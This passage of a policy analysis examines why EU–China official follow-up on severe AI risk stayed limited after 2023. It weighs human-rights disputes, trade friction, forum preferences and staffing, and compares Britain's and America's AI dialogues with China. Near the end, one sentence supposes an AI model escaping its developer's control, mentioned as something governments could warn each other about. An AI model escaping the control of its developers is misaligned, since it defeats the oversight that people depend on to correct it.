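At the Hangzhou round table in September 2026, participants raised other issues besides loss of control. According to 王, Miao Wei called for governance that covers AI from data collection to final use, and for countries to cooperate against cross-border crimes involving AI.

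The crime proposal could be fairly practical. If fraudsters in one country clone the voice of a victim in another, police in both countries need to trace the same calls and payments. China and the United States already cooperate against online fraud, and Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that this had produced good results. European and Chinese police could exchange evidence about AI fraud without comparing Europe's and China's most advanced models, but that would do little about extreme risks. The participants in Hangzhou were advisers and could only recommend such work.

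Standards experts can help at a more technical level by agreeing on definitions and ways of measuring results, which would make later cooperation between governments easier. For example, two laboratories can't compare their results if only one of them counts a vague answer to a dangerous question as a refusal.

At an April 2024 seminar on AI in the EU and China, Margot Dor of ETSI explained the EU's AI legislation, its timetable and its plans for standards, and a Chinese engineer introduced China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance and its group for international cooperation, according to SESEC. Participants learned how the other side's system worked and whom they might contact. The organisers hoped for regular exchanges but reported no joint standard or shared test. To move from such exchanges to joint work on AI risk, officials would have had to give the experts a task, such as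 agreeing on how to measure whether a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack.

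## Why official EU–China follow-up on AI risk was limited: the explanations compared

Neither the Commission nor the Chinese government appears to have explained publicly why the two sides did so little together on severe AI risks after 2023. Analysts have suggested reasons, but most were writing about EU–China relations as a whole or about Europe's position in AI. The fullest account of AI cooperation itself is a chapter by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS in *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (di Carlo, 2025), an EU-funded collection by European and Chinese experts.

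| Explanation | Argued or inferred |
|---|---|
| Conflict over human rights and surveillance | Argued directly about AI |
| Trade disputes, de-risking and Russia's war | Argued about relations in general; the link to AI is mostly an inference |
| The Commission's preference for the G7 and the UN | The preference is documented; that it displaced bilateral talks is an inference |
| China's preference for Washington or European capitals | Mostly an inference from whom China met |
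| The EU had little to offer | Argued about Europe's AI industry; the link to the talks is an inference |
| Changes of personnel and no office in charge | The changes are documented; their effect is an inference |

### Human rights and surveillance

Arcesati thinks Europeans were right to reject Chinese uses of AI that endanger human rights. But she argues that because EU institutions and national governments knew too little about China, they let this rejection become a barrier to "almost any form of engagement" on AI governance, even where the two sides might have agreed. She writes that many people treat engagement with China on AI as taboo.

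Her argument fits the Commission's press release of September 2023, which included the complaint about human rights and left out extreme risks. However, other governments have criticised China and still held AI talks with it. American officials raised China's misuse of AI during the Geneva talks. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he had raised human rights with Xi in Beijing in January 2026. Four months later, Britain and China held a second round of their AI dialogue, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026).

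The British criticism may have been gentler than the Commission's. The UK government's *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026) mentions only "areas of concern", and CFR's *China in Europe* (2026) says Starmer reportedly did not raise the imprisonment of Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong publisher and British citizen. The Commission put its complaint in the same sentence as the AI Act. How a government criticises China may affect what it can discuss afterwards, but a conflict over human rights can't by itself explain why Britain got a dedicated AI dialogue and the EU didn't.

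### Trade, de-risking and Russia

On 3 October 2023, two weeks after Jourová left Beijing, the Commission chose AI as one of four technologies to assess for risks to Europe's economic security. According to MERICS's *EU risk assessment + Borrell and Wang dialogue*, the concerns included technology leaking abroad, and the assessment was likely to show indirectly that China was a core worry. The Commission was therefore trying to discuss AI with China while working out how to protect European AI from China.

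Before the July 2025 summit, the two sides were also fighting over rare earths, medical devices and tariffs on electric cars, MERICS noted. In an interview with Politico, Jourová had repeated von der Leyen's warning about China's dealings with Russia, according to European Interest.

All this took up time and goodwill, but the American case counts strongly against trade as the main explanation. The United States restricts China's access to AI chips much more severely than the EU does, yet it held AI talks with China in September 2026 in the same round as talks on tariff cuts, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The EU and China had set up their own trade and investment mechanism three months earlier, and could have added AI to its four lines of work.

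De-risking probably did more to limit technical cooperation. Arcesati warns that joint work on testing models could give a country technology with military uses or show it weaknesses in a rival's systems. American sanctions on Chinese laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of AI may also discourage Europeans from working with them. These are good reasons to keep test results secret, but much weaker reasons to avoid a meeting on, say, which AI incidents governments should report to each other.

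### The Commission's preference for wider forums

In Beijing, Jourová proposed global governance of AI, and no published account of the 2023 meetings mentions her or von der Leyen asking for a separate EU–China dialogue on AI. To some extent the EU got what it asked for, since both sides later supported the UN's scientific panel. Arcesati notes that the Commission has emphasised cooperation with democracies and contrasted democracies' approach to AI with that of authoritarian governments.

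But a government can take part in multilateral and bilateral talks at the same time. Britain invited China to Bletchley and later met it bilaterally. China does the same with the United States. On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China's new dialogue with Washington meant a change of policy. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the Americans, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

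Global forums may also be getting less useful as a substitute. Gómez-Hernández and García García (2026), in *Anti-scale regulations*, accept that the EU and China once laid foundations for cooperation on AI, but think their rivalry has become "a dispute over forums and coalitions". Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, also see China trying to build alternative institutions. A more hopeful policy brief from CSDS (2026), a Brussels research centre, argues that Europe's support for multilateralism and rules could give it an opening with China.

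### Whether China preferred other partners

China gave Washington more attention. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, calls the United States and China "the world's two leading AI powers" and finds it remarkable that they went more than two years without official AI talks. Among European governments, France had agreed the most joint statements with China, including the one on AI, according to MERICS's *Resilient engagement playbook*.

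There is no public record of China refusing an EU request for AI talks, and several Chinese statements suggest that it would have agreed. Li Qiang proposed a digital partnership in 2023, and Chinese officials signalled interest in AI cooperation again in July 2025. The month before, an opinion article in China Daily, a state newspaper, had called for a high-level China–EU dialogue on AI governance, a joint task force and regular meetings that would include regulators. The article wasn't an official offer, but the paper is unlikely to have printed it if the leadership had opposed the idea. Official Chinese interest was mostly commercial, so a dialogue might still have left out severe risks.

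### What the EU had to offer

According to Fudan University's *Europe Can Regulate AI Use, But Struggles to Support AI*, Daniel Gros, an economist at Bocconi University in Milan, argues that Europe does a lot of AI research but lacks large technology companies to turn it into products. Arcesati makes the related point that EU institutions mostly regulate American and Chinese systems. One could infer that Chinese officials had little to learn from those institutions.

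Britain is a useful test of this too. It also has few frontier developers of its own, since its best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google. But it has the AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Singer (2024) argued in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that Britain already had the expertise to judge which technical exchanges with China would be safe. The EU's AI Office didn't exist in September 2023, and according to Arcesati it doesn't yet have the money or organisation to do the British institute's job.

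The explanation is therefore more convincing if it concerns expertise in testing models rather than companies. Even then, it explains a lack of joint work better than a lack of meetings, because the Nordic countries got a promise of dialogue without having a comparable testing body.

The EU also has more to offer now than it did in 2023. It can restrict Chinese developers' access to a large market, which gives them and their government a reason to understand how the Commission judges risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* suggests that Europe could become a trusted broker between other powers by developing ways to verify what they do with AI, such as tracking hardware and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter. But the paper advises Europe to work first with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, not China.

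### People and offices

British officials visited Tsinghua University twice before the official UK–China dialogue began. *Delegation from UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office Visits Institute* (Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, 2024) reports that a Foreign Office technology team met AI governance scholars there on 31 July 2024. *UK-China Lunch Meeting on AI Governance at Tsinghua University’s I-AIIG* (Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, 2025) reports that Chris Jones led another British group there in January 2025. Jones and Sun Xiaobo co-chaired the first official dialogue in May 2025 and the second in May 2026. Because the same two officials chaired both meetings, they could resume where they had stopped, and each knew whom to contact in between.

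Ministers also defended the contact. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026) that the Foreign Secretary, Yvette Cooper, named AI in June 2026 among the fields where Britain wanted deeper cooperation. Alliance News reported in *UK's Cooper in Beijing defends warming relations towards China* (2026) that on the same trip she accused those who opposed engagement of "cancel culture" foreign policy. She was under pressure at home over Lai and the treatment of Uyghurs.

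Jourová was standing in for Vestager when she made her proposal, and she was not a member of the Commission that took office in December 2024. After the 2023 summit, Przychodniak had warned that EU policy on China would remain unclear until the European elections in June 2024. No published document assigns Jourová's proposal to a successor or to the AI Office, which was busy preparing to enforce the AI Act.

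Turnover alone doesn't explain the limited follow-up, because Britain changed its government in July 2024, between Bletchley and the first AI dialogue. The difference seems to be that British officials stayed responsible for AI risk and had ministers' support. This is an inference, but it also fits the EU's experience with industrial data, where companies kept complaining and the Commission's trade department had the job of dealing with their complaints. Nobody in Brussels had a comparable job on AI risk, so quarrels over rights and trade, which others worked around, were probably enough to stop the follow-up.

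The British example shows only that the EU could probably have held a dedicated meeting on AI, not that the meeting would have made dangerous models any safer. Britain is one government and doesn't need the agreement of 27 others, and the published accounts of its two AI dialogues don't mention severe risks.

### Chinese criticism and European replies

Some Chinese commentators put most of the blame on Europe. *对华AI合作，欧洲需走出“多重设防”* (2026), published in July by the state newspaper Global Times, urges Europe in its title to abandon its "multiple defences" in AI cooperation with China. The writer, a deputy head of the Tsinghua institute that Jourová visited in 2023, argues that Europe wants to depend less on American technology, is highly suspicious of Chinese technology, and has been slow to develop its own. The writer adds that without a European AI industry, Europe's rules may have no practical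 effect or may mainly restrict European companies.

In di Carlo's collection, the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, argues more broadly that governments use security arguments selectively against competitors. Its main example is the treatment of TikTok. It wants every company to face the same evidence-based reviews, whatever its nationality.

Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign-policy chief, answered such complaints in Beijing in October 2023, saying that de-risking was not aimed at China and that China had long had similar policies of its own, MERICS reported. Arcesati adds that Beijing strictly controls its experts' contacts with foreigners, and that China is a major source of cyberattacks on Europe, which leaves little room for cooperation against hackers' misuse of AI.

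The Tsinghua writer has a point about Europe's industry, but restrictions on Chinese products don't stop regulators from meeting, as the American case shows. The most useful part of the article is its proposal that regulators, companies and researchers on both sides cooperate on safety assessments, standards and supervised trials of new products. Arcesati, a European critic of Chinese surveillance, recommends some of the same work as this Chinese critic of EU policy. Arcesati's list of low-risk subjects includes frameworks for testing models, as well as emergency preparedness and ways to keep weapons technology from spreading.

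### Whether the EU should have done more

Jourová set modest expectations after the September meeting, saying "We cannot resolve our concerns and different views in one day" and promising to maintain the dialogue, according to EUbusiness. IAPP's *EU, China discuss AI, more during digital dialogue* (2023) reported that Breton described the meeting as an opportunity to introduce the EU's digital rules. Uznańska, who valued the December summit mainly for keeping channels open, thought both sides wanted to continue cooperating on AI regulation. On this view, two sides that disagreed about trade, Russia and human rights could expect no more than a general exchange.

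That judgement was fair in 2023, when a general first conversation could still have led to a second. It is harder to defend now because the High-level Digital Dialogue doesn't seem to have met again.

Others want the EU to do more. The French researcher Tom Abram supports cooperation in an ISDP interview titled *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026). Charles Michel, who had left AI out of his published statements at the 2023 summit, said in June 2026 that the EU and China needed "multilateral and bilateral frameworks" on AI to exchange views and reduce risks, according to China Daily's *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026). He was speaking at an event organised by the China–Europe business school where he now teaches, and he may have meant commercial risks as much as catastrophic ones. Jens Eskelund, who has led the European Chamber of Commerce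 in China, writes in Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026) that the only question left is where and how to cooperate, but he is mostly concerned with shared standards, supply chains and green manufacturing.

The case that the EU missed an opportunity is strongest for small steps. Arcesati thinks major EU–China agreements on AI are out of reach, but that the EU could give political backing to expert meetings and build its own knowledge of Chinese models. Neither would have required Beijing to change its policies, and the EU could have started both in 2024.

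The opposite worry is that talks would make Chinese uses of AI look respectable. Nobody seems to have published this argument about EU–China AI talks specifically. The closest examples are appeals to UK Prime Minister Keir Starmer before his visit to Beijing. ARTICLE 19 urged him to prioritise human rights in his talks there in its *Letter to the UK Prime Minister on China* (2026), and Amnesty International UK made a similar demand in *Starmer must confront China’s human rights abuses not trade them away* (2026). Both wanted him to use the talks to press China rather than avoid them.

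In AI, the worry is most serious where the same technology serves both safety and censorship. Methods that train a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents can also train it to refuse questions about Xinjiang, so a European agency that helped improve them could also help Chinese censors. A joint text praising "responsible" AI would carry a similar risk if it ignored surveillance. An agreement to warn each other about a model that has escaped its developer's control would help Beijing much less in either way. Singer takes a similar position for Britain, rejecting cooperation on China's content rules but supporting it on emergency preparedness and independent safety research.
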